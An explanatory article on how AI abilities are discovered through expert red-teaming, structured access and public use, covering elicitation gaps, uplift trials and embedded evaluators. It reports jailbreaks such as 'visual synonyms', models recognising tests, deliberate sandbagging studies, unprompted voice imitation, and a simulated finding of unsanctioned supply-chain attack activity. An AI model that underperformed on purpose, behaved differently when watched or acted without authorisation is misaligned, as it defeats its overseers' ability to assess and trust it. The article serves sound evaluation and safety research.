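# Expert testing and public use as ways of discovering what AI systems can do

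## What does it mean to discover an ability, and why are some still unknown at release?

A large language model is a program that writes text by estimating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts a huge body of text well. They then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The resulting model can translate, write software, take exams and look for flaws in computer systems. Developers don't program these abilities individually, and no one has a full list of them when training ends.

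People discover what a system can do by two routes. One is controlled access, in which selected people use the system on agreed terms, before general release or instead of it. The other is public use, in which anyone who signs up or downloads the model uses it for their own purposes. Each route can produce very different kinds of findings, and much confusion about AI testing comes from treating those findings as if they were the same.

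### Capabilities, propensities and weak safeguards

A capability is something a system can do under at least some conditions, whether or not anyone has yet made it do so. An everyday example is solving a multi-step school arithmetic problem, and a hazardous one is carrying out an attack on a computer network from start to finish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has two practice networks for testing whether models can carry out such attacks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both.

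A propensity is how often a system does something in ordinary use without anyone pushing it to. For example, a 2022 OpenAI model tended to add needless steps after reaching the right answer to a sum, and to end on a wrong one. A more hazardous example is AISI's report of 28 September 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. The finding is about propensity, and not only the ability to mount such an attack, because nobody had authorised the activity.

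The remaining kind of finding concerns safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a system from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals or a filter on requests. An input that gets past them is called a jailbreak. For example, a shop might instruct its chat assistant to discuss only orders and deliveries, and a teenager might get it to write a history essay by calling the essay a complaint. The teenager has discovered a way around the instructions, since everybody already knew the model could write essays. In a more hazardous case, a developer knows that its model has dangerous biological knowledge and trains it to refuse, then learns that some rewording of the question still gets an answer.

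Capabilities, propensities and jailbreaks need different evidence. One or two successes are enough to establish a capability once luck is ruled out. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent runs solved it. No number of failures establishes that the capability is absent. A propensity is the rate at which a model behaves in a certain way, so testers have to measure it over repeated trials, under conditions that resemble real use. A single working input is enough to establish a jailbreak, and the developer can often block that input without changing what the model can do.

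The categories overlap in one case, when a developer has only tested a version that refuses dangerous questions. The first successful jailbreak then reveals both a flaw in the safeguard and an ability that nobody had measured.

### Why the list is incomplete

The first stage of training has one measurable aim, better prediction, and the model gains skills as a by-product. Developers then test for the skills they have thought of, mostly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers. Other skills may still be unknown at release because nobody thought to test for them.

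People also cannot discover abilities by trying every possible instruction. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an instruction is seven tokens long, about the length of a short sentence. There are 50,000⁷ such sequences, or roughly 8 × 10³², and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need some 25 million billion years. Almost all of them are gibberish, so people search far more selectively, but they look where they expect to find something and can miss abilities they don't expect.

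The largest difficulty is that a model has no single level of performance. The result depends on the wording of the prompt, whether the model can use tools such as a calculator or a web browser, how much computation the tester allows, and any further training. Using these means to get a model to show an ability is called elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the same model can do with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation set-up is really a claim about a testing configuration, and that most of the literature makes such claims. It also cites work by METR, an organisation that tests how well models carry out long tasks by themselves, in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain tasks much more than changing the model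 version did. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that testers have sometimes brought out latent abilities long after a model's release.

### One sentence and an arithmetic test

A well-known example is *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), by a team at the University of Tokyo and Google Research. The team used OpenAI's text-davinci-002 through the interface that OpenAI sold to outside programmers. They had not trained the model and had no access to its weights.

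The researchers first gave the model a question and began its answer with "Let's think step by step", which led it to write out some reasoning. They then fed the question and the reasoning back in, followed by a phrase asking for the final answer, and took the first number the model produced. For comparison, they gave the same model the same questions with only the phrase asking for the answer.

Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that need several steps of arithmetic, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, another multi-step set. A tester who had run only the plain version in early 2022 would have wrongly concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic, underestimating its accuracy by a factor of about four. Google's PaLM model also improved on MultiArith, from 25.5% to 66.1%.

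The 78.7% score still understated what the OpenAI model could do. The model reached 93.0% when Kojima and colleagues put eight solved problems, with the reasoning written out, in front of each question. With eight solved problems but no reasoning, it reached only 33.8%. Earlier researchers had tried worked examples but had not published what happened without any, and early users had played with similar wordings without measuring them widely.

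It would have been hard to guess how much the wording mattered. The team tried adding 16 different sentences to the prompt on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, and a sentence about the earth being round gave 9.3%, well below the score with no added sentence.

Prompting for step-by-step reasoning gave no clear gain on common-sense questions and did little for small models. Some of the apparent gains also came from formatting. On a task about tracking a coin through four flips, the model scored 12.8% with one phrase asking for the answer and 53.8% with another, both without step-by-step reasoning. The arithmetic gain survives this check, as step-by-step reasoning still raised the MultiArith score from 22.7% to 79.3% with the second phrase. But the coin task shows that an elicitation gap can come from a test that marks answers badly, as well as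 from a hidden skill.

### Pricing the improvements that come after training

Adding one sentence is an extreme case of a larger class of techniques that people apply to a model after its initial training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected such techniques and estimated how much each improved performance. Because ten extra points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten on a quiz, they expressed each improvement as the amount of extra training compute that would have produced the same gain.

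The compute-equivalent gain measures how much a technique improves a model. It is the estimated compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the technique, divided by the compute used to train the original model. For example, OpenAI researchers trained a second model to grade candidate solutions to mathematics problems. A model with 6 billion parameters (weights) that submitted the best-graded of 100 attempts beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had no grader. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 26 times as much compute to train, so the grader's gain is more than 26.

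| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Grading 100 attempts and submitting the best | over 26 on one mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
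| An agent program that plans, tests and retries | over 10 on one programming benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | about 10% | unchanged |

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5 and some were above 20, while the extra training typically cost under 1% of the original. Very few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, but many can afford a hundredth or a thousandth of the price, and any of them may make the model more capable than it was when its developer last tested it.

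These numbers are less reliable than their precision suggests. Davidson and colleagues took results from other people's papers rather than running experiments, and they say that they lack high confidence in any single estimate. A calculator that gives a gain of 20 on arithmetic does not make a model as useful overall as one trained with 20 times the compute, because more training tends to improve performance on all kinds of tasks. A curve that Davidson and colleagues fitted to one mathematics result gave a gain of 1,200,000, which they treat as a sign that the curve is wrong. Published techniques are also mostly ones that worked, so the average gain from whatever a random outsider might try is surely lower. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a later attempt to project such gains over time, involves a lot of guesswork by its own account.

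The direction still seems right. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from over 100 experts, finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. To leave room for what others will add, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which a developer would switch on protective measures before measured ability reaches the level it considers dangerous.

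### Newer evidence on the elicitation gap

Developers now routinely train models to reason step by step, so that gap has mostly closed. The recent evidence concerns how long a tester lets the model work.

McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many subjects, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens increased scores by 11.9 points. But scores on a benchmark of software repairs and one of medical conversations each rose by only about 0.3 points. A test with a small budget can therefore understate a model's ability by a lot or hardly at all,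 and the tester cannot tell which without running the longer test. Newer models generally achieved more at the large budgets, so a fixed budget may understate ability more with each generation.

The test conditions were somewhat generous to the models. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of up to 999 submissions was correct, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath figure is based on 12 problems, and its margin of error is nearly as large as the gain. A person with a hard medical question has nobody to confirm the answer, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for such uses. But an attacker finds out at once whether a break-in worked, so the generous conditions look fairly realistic for hacking.

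The gap is also clearest in hacking. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the full budget cost around $10 and the most expensive under $60, so one determined person could easily afford it. Evaluators spend more because they run many tasks many times. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same absolute amount, though AISI cautions that its samples were too small to establish the true rates. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they tested on short hacking exercises were still improving when the tokens ran out, so the models' maximum performance is unknown.

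Tests can also overestimate what a system can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that benchmark tasks resemble the tasks on which current training methods work well, so a high score may not carry over to messier work. It also distinguishes an agent's average performance, which takes a large sample to measure, from the best it can do when people help it past incidental failures. Best performance matters more for early warning of danger, and ordinary benchmarks are badly suited to measuring it.

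### Models that recognise tests, and models that underperform

The model, as well as the tester, can contribute to this gap. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured it by showing models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which came from tests. They scored each model by how reliably it ranked test transcripts above real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest.

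Part of that signal reflects style. In a side experiment, all the models judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use, and the writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores. Sorting transcripts on request is also a capability, which differs from a model's propensity to consider, during a task, whether it is being tested and to act on that thought. Li and colleagues leave that propensity aside as too immature to measure well.

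It is not yet clear how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results. A model might behave well because it detects a test, behave badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has consequences, or perform below its ability on a test of dangerous skills. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as before, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Bengio and colleagues write that, because of this problem, dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

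Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could detect it. One team prepared two models that did worse than they could on certain tests and three honest models with odd habits meant to mislead the testers. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal signals. They found one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly identified all three honest models as sandbaggers.

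With a further 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the testers still classified only two correctly. However, training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full scores in every model that had been deliberately underperforming. It sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, which made it a poor way to tell which models had been underperforming on purpose. This matters little to someone who wants to know what a model can do, rather than why it scored badly before.

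Other work also finds that further training can recover abilities that prompting cannot. Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompts could recover deliberately hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but only further training worked for writing code. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes further training as the most widely adopted method and a strong one that needs only a few correct demonstrations. All of this evidence comes from models that researchers had altered on purpose. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to recover from such models than from one that came to underperform on its own, and no one has a naturally occurring example for comparison. Demonstrations also require a tester who already knows what a correct answer looks like, so they cannot help find an ability that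 nobody has imagined.

### Who looks, and how deeply

What people find therefore depends a good deal on the access they have. The arrangements form a rough ladder.

| Who | How many people look | How deeply they can look | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer staff | test teams, plus employees who use the model for their own work | weights, internal signals, further training, versions without refusals | yes |
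| Government and contracted evaluators | small specialist teams | mostly prompts and tools; sometimes early versions or weaker safeguards | yes, where access is voluntary |
| Trusted partners | selected companies and researchers | prompts and tools, on their own real problems | yes, under the agreement |
| Bounty hunters, whom developers pay for reporting flaws | as many as the scheme admits | prompts, aimed at one stated kind of flaw | yes, though they keep what they learned |
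| Public users | up to hundreds of millions | the finished product, with its safeguards on | yes, by closing accounts or the product |
| Holders of open weights, meaning published ones | anyone with suitable hardware | weights, internal signals, further training, removal of safeguards | no |

An official evaluator such as AISI can test a model and still lack information that its developer has. AISI has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and Anthropic gave it two successive versions of Mythos Preview to examine. But The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has no regulatory power and that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models. A developer's staff have that information, but they also have a release date and a shared idea of what the model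 is for.

The public includes far more people than expert test teams do, but has less access to the models. Both numbers and access help people discover abilities. Kojima and colleagues had only the access of a paying customer, and their discovery took an idea and some patience. In the sandbagging contest, by contrast, one training example uncovered what more hours of prompting probably would not have. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Together, these users make a wider range of requests than any test team could write, but almost none of them can train the model, and few are looking for anything in particular.

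When a model's weights are open, anyone who downloads it can apply the strongest elicitation methods researchers have, usually for under 1% of the original training cost. If someone finds something dangerous this way, the developer cannot recall the copies.

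## What does controlled expert testing find, and what does it miss?

In expert testing, a few specialists examine a model, often with access that the public lacks. A common form is external red-teaming, in which a developer asks outsiders to act as adversaries and search for harmful abilities, failures and weak safeguards. OpenAI has done this with its leading models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs these exercises.

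### How a red-teaming exercise works

OpenAI has four goals for expert testing: to discover new risks, to see whether its safeguards hold up under attack, to draw on expertise its own staff lack, and to reduce conflicts of interest by getting an assessment from people outside the company. Testers attacking DALL-E's safeguards, for example, found that they could get past the block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", meaning requests for something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened the block before release. For the o1 models, it drew on outside expertise by having scientists test how well the models could plan biological experiments.

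After seeing early test results, OpenAI's staff begin an exercise by deciding which areas matter most. They try to state who might be harmed, by whom and how, and then recruit people suited to testing for those harms. They gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, but were more concerned with misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3. Recruits may also differ in education, age, gender, country and language, and they can add topics to the company's initial list.

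Staff then choose which version of the model to give testers, and each option has a drawback. An early version without safeguards shows the model's underlying abilities, but it is harder to use and may be less capable than the finished model. A version with all its safeguards is closer to what the public will use, but it may lack the monitoring and account bans of the released product. Testers can examine the complete product only after release, when the public already has access to it.

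The interface also affects what testers look for. A programming interface lets them send thousands of requests, the ordinary chat product shows them what users will see, and a special testing site can display several answers to one request side by side. Written instructions describe the model, its known safeguards, the priority areas and how to report a problem. OpenAI keeps the instructions open-ended when it wants to find new risks and specifies the threat in advance when it wants to check a known one.

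Testers record each request and the model's answer, the type of problem, a severity rating and their reasons for the rating. OpenAI's staff check each finding against the company's policies. Sometimes no policy covers it, and they have to write one or change their minds about how the model should behave.

The last step turns findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI staff had GPT-4 write many requests similar to the testers' requests. A classifier built on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model that passes requests on to DALL-E 3 had refused the bad ones or reworded them sufficiently. OpenAI could run these tests quickly and cheaply on later systems.

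In the most striking finding that Ahmad and colleagues report, testers noticed that GPT-4o, a model people can talk to aloud, sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. This showed both a capability, copying a voice from a conversation, and a propensity to use it unprompted. The behavior raised a risk of fraud and impersonation, and it was also a product fault, since the assistant was supposed to use only a few preset voices. OpenAI added safeguards and built a test that detects when the output departs from the preset voice. Ahmad and colleagues say human testers are most useful in cases like this, where the product is new and nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure.

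These are OpenAI's own examples of success, so they cannot show how many problems the testers missed. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the method. Findings go out of date as the company changes the model, and the exercises are expensive. Thinking like an attacker all day can harm testers, and early access may give them an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, people also need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

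### What deeper access adds

OpenAI's arrangement is an example of structured access. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that a developer should keep a powerful model on its own computers and let people use it through a controlled service. The developer can then restrict dangerous uses and prevent users from altering the model, neither of which it can do once it has handed over the weights.

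This also locks out researchers who want to study the model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, propose giving them only the minimum access their research needs, so that the model itself doesn't spread. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a post from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests special logins that give them deeper access than paying customers get.

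The access a tester needs depends on what they want to know. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels of access.

| Level of access | What the tester can do | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | send requests and read answers | benchmarks, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error |
| Grey-box | also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | attacks guided by those probabilities |
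| White-box | see and alter everything inside the model | attacks computed from the weights, study of internal signals, further training |
| Outside-the-box | read about training data, methods and the developer's own test results | better-aimed tests, tracing a fault to its cause |

A tester with black-box access can't try every possible request and has to guess which ones matter. The tester also can't separate the parts of the system. When a chatbot doesn't answer a question, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the model may be able to answer without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

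A version without refusals solves part of this, since the tester no longer mistakes refusal for inability. Visible reasoning can help the tester see whether the model failed at the last step or never understood the task, and sometimes whether it suspected a test. A tester who can train the model further, known as fine-tuning, can search for abilities that no request has brought out. For example, in the sandbagging contest of Taylor and colleagues, training on one example restored scores that prompting had left low. A tester with the weights can compute which changes to a request would make a forbidden answer more likely, rather than trying changes one by one.

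Casper and colleagues describe a way to give outsiders deeper access to a model, in which auditors run whatever they like on it through an interface but cannot copy its weights. They also discuss secure rooms and legal agreements, which other industries already use for audits.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, another 2024 paper on auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum an audit requires but also finds advantages in it. The results show how the system would behave in practice, the method works on any kind of model, and the developer takes fewer risks than with deeper access. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deeper access can help with thorough elicitation, but they think the levels OpenAI offers are enough to assess the risks that matter for a release.

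These positions partly address different questions. Testing the product is the right way to learn what it will do for an ordinary customer, but learning what a determined thief could get out of stolen weights requires doing what the thief would do. Both sides also have interests at stake. Casper and colleagues include three people from Apollo Research, which evaluates models for developers. They complain that Google lobbied the European Union in 2021 with the unsupported claim that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code.

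### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Red-teaming mostly yields examples. To measure a dangerous ability, evaluators need a fixed task that they can give to different models, such as attacking one of AISI's practice networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how Anthropic's model did on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

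AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per run. It was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on AISI's other network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers there, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

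Anthropic later supplied a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The change from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement. It came without a new model launch, so the date of a test matters as well as the model's name.

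AISI's test networks have no human defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it access, and says it doesn't know whether the model can attack well-defended ones. Anthropic had considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has examined the case made by sceptics, who reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe.

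The first half of that reply has some support, as GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. The second half is weaker, because a quiet few weeks after a launch may mean that the ability is harmless, that safeguards worked, or that nobody with bad intentions had yet put in the effort. Tests on a simulated network can't establish which explanation is right. But they did show, without endangering real computers, that the model could link dozens of steps together, which the exercises on single skills could not show.

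AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks is already becoming too easy. Mythos Preview solves the six longest tasks on every attempt, and each would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on this collection, even though this understates their ability, because without the limit they succeed too often for AISI to estimate how long a task they can handle. It is now building networks with active defences.

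### Novices in a laboratory

AISI's test shows what a model can do more or less by itself. In biology the pressing question is usually how much a model helps a person. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure this uplift as a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

The people without AI still have search engines, textbooks and other ordinary tools. A value of 1 means the AI adds nothing, and a value of 2 means people do twice as well with it.

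U is very hard to learn from public use. People who turn to an AI system for laboratory help differ from those who don't, and nobody can observe how well the users would have done with a search engine instead. Random assignment deals with this by creating two groups that differ, on average, only in whether they have the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues note that red-teaming reports rarely include such a comparison, and that the exercises tend to stop once the model has produced something harmful, before anyone learns whether a person could use it.

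Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with software blocking every known AI tool.

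Together, the five tasks modelled the steps a scientist takes to make a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless stand-in for the virus. They ranged from measuring out small volumes of liquid to growing cells and assembling DNA. Participants got safety training and a goal for each task, but no method or advice. Two coordinators collected both groups' samples and shuffled them together so that the people who measured the results didn't know who had used AI.

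The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a ratio (U) of about 0.8. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Even that difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but it was larger and met the standard among people who attended nearly every session. Of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, 21 were completed by more people in the AI group than in the other group.

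So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't show whether AI helped a little, doubled people's success or did nothing, but it does make very large effects unlikely. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be able to detect, and Hong and colleagues' results for the core tasks rule out an improvement that large with 95% confidence.

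Leading models beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but in the trial, novices with those models hardly did better than novices without them. Both the models and the users were partly responsible. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. The users may not have known what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

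This result is not good evidence that current systems are safe. The participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, well before Mythos Preview. They were also average novices, whereas a criminal might be unusually skilled or persistent, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The study also left out getting materials and setting up a laboratory, which may be the hardest part for a criminal.

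Smaller studies have mostly asked people to plan on paper. In the table that Vaccaro and colleagues compiled, U ranges from 0.94 to 2.5 across these studies. The highest comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Opus 4, in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Several studies didn't publish their sample size, and two had only eight or ten people in each group. A model may well help more with writing a plan than with carrying it out, so the planning studies and the laboratory trial don't necessarily contradict each other. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices.

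### How instructions steer the search

A trial like this is designed to answer one carefully chosen question. Red-teaming is meant to find problems nobody thought to ask about, but its organisers still have to instruct the testers, and those instructions affect what the testers find.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people and 190 on automated attacks. The instructions ranged from little more than a request to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with a list of its subtypes, so two exercises described as testing the same system for the same harm might have had almost nothing in common.

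They then ran an experiment using five sets of instructions from real exercises by Anthropic, Meta, AISI and others. They rewrote each set in nine ways, naming one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological or loss of personal autonomy) at one of three levels of detail, which made 45 sets. An AI model followed each set to write 100 attacks on each of five target models, revising its attempts as it went, for 22,500 attacks in all. One of the five targets was the attacking model itself. Another AI model judged whether each attack had worked, and 20,812 results were usable.

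| What differed in the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly, in medium detail, or precisely | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long text | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without worked examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of the harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Some differences were much larger for a single model. On GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, compared with 5.3% when they named one particular poison. An organiser who asked only about the poison would have overrated that model's safeguards. Across the experiment, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (about 1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that a finding of few harms reflects the exercise's instructions as well as the model.

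The effect is modest. The measured properties of the instructions explained only about 6% of the variation in results, and most averages in the table differ by a few percentage points. The comparison of instructions with and without examples is between two groups of templates, and with only five templates, the groups could easily differ in some other way. A request for a named poison is also a different task from a request for physical harm in general, so a lower success rate partly reflects stronger safeguards against that request. No people took part in the study. The pattern held when a leading commercial model wrote the attacks, but human testers may ignore their instructions, get bored or follow a hunch. The study also counts successful attacks, while someone looking for unknown risks would care more about how many different problems the attacks revealed.

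The general point holds despite these doubts, since testers who spend a week on bias are unlikely to report that a model is good at hacking. It also matters because developers promise so little about looking for new risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 developers and found that none commits to a process for identifying new kinds of risk. All 12 scored between 0 and 10% on that item, including OpenAI, which lists finding new risks as a goal of its red-teaming. The scores cover only written policies, and the companies may do more than they promise.

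### Little time, little money and few repeats

Outsiders can seldom check the results of expert testing. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that many exercises take place in private and produce only a few lines in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told a technology conference that trust in an evaluation depends largely on whether someone else can reproduce it, which requires access to the model. According to Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*, she added that the software around a model matters so much that a weaker model with better software could easily beat a leading one. A second team could therefore get a different result from the same model by using different software.

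Time is also short. In July 2026 some evaluators said they now got days with a new model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several teams often share one connection to the model with a usage cap, which they hit before they can run a large test. This is a serious handicap because a model's abilities can depend heavily on the token budget. A team in that position could hardly repeat AISI's ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

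Good tests are also getting expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. When he raised this with an AI company, it suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would mean testing it on other people's systems.

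Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thinks evaluators get both short testing windows and limited access because developers let them in voluntarily, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with developers. If he is right, giving evaluators a right to test would help more than giving them more money.

### What evaluators and developers propose

Many evaluators now want to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model just before launch comes too late, since a model can do harm during development or internal use. It also points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and that questioning the model would not reveal these risks. Apollo therefore asks for the same access that employees have. Apollo would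 gain business from this, but the argument fits the evidence on access fairly well. Embedding would do less to widen the range of things testers think to look for, because it adds only a few people.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors and will give details within weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. The article also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees who, the company says, broke its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two also described fear among OpenAI's staff, which the company disputes. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but embedded evaluators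 will need employees to feel free to talk to them.

Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they judge. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, describes this as a possible conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and critics questioned whether the firm was qualified.

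AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, proposes that no AI company should own a stake in an evaluator, and that evaluators should have no other significant business with AI companies and receive no payment that depends on their findings. It also proposes that companies admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their methods, the access they had and their disagreements. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore what they find.

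In September, California's governor signed one act that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a register of evaluators. A group of experts is due to advise in November on whether to make embedding compulsory for the most powerful systems and what should count as an adequate audit.

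## What has public use revealed that testing had not?

Expert testers, even embedded ones, mostly test for what they have thought of, and the argument for learning through release starts from that limit. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. The company releases a system, watches what people do with it, and uses the lessons to make the next system safer.

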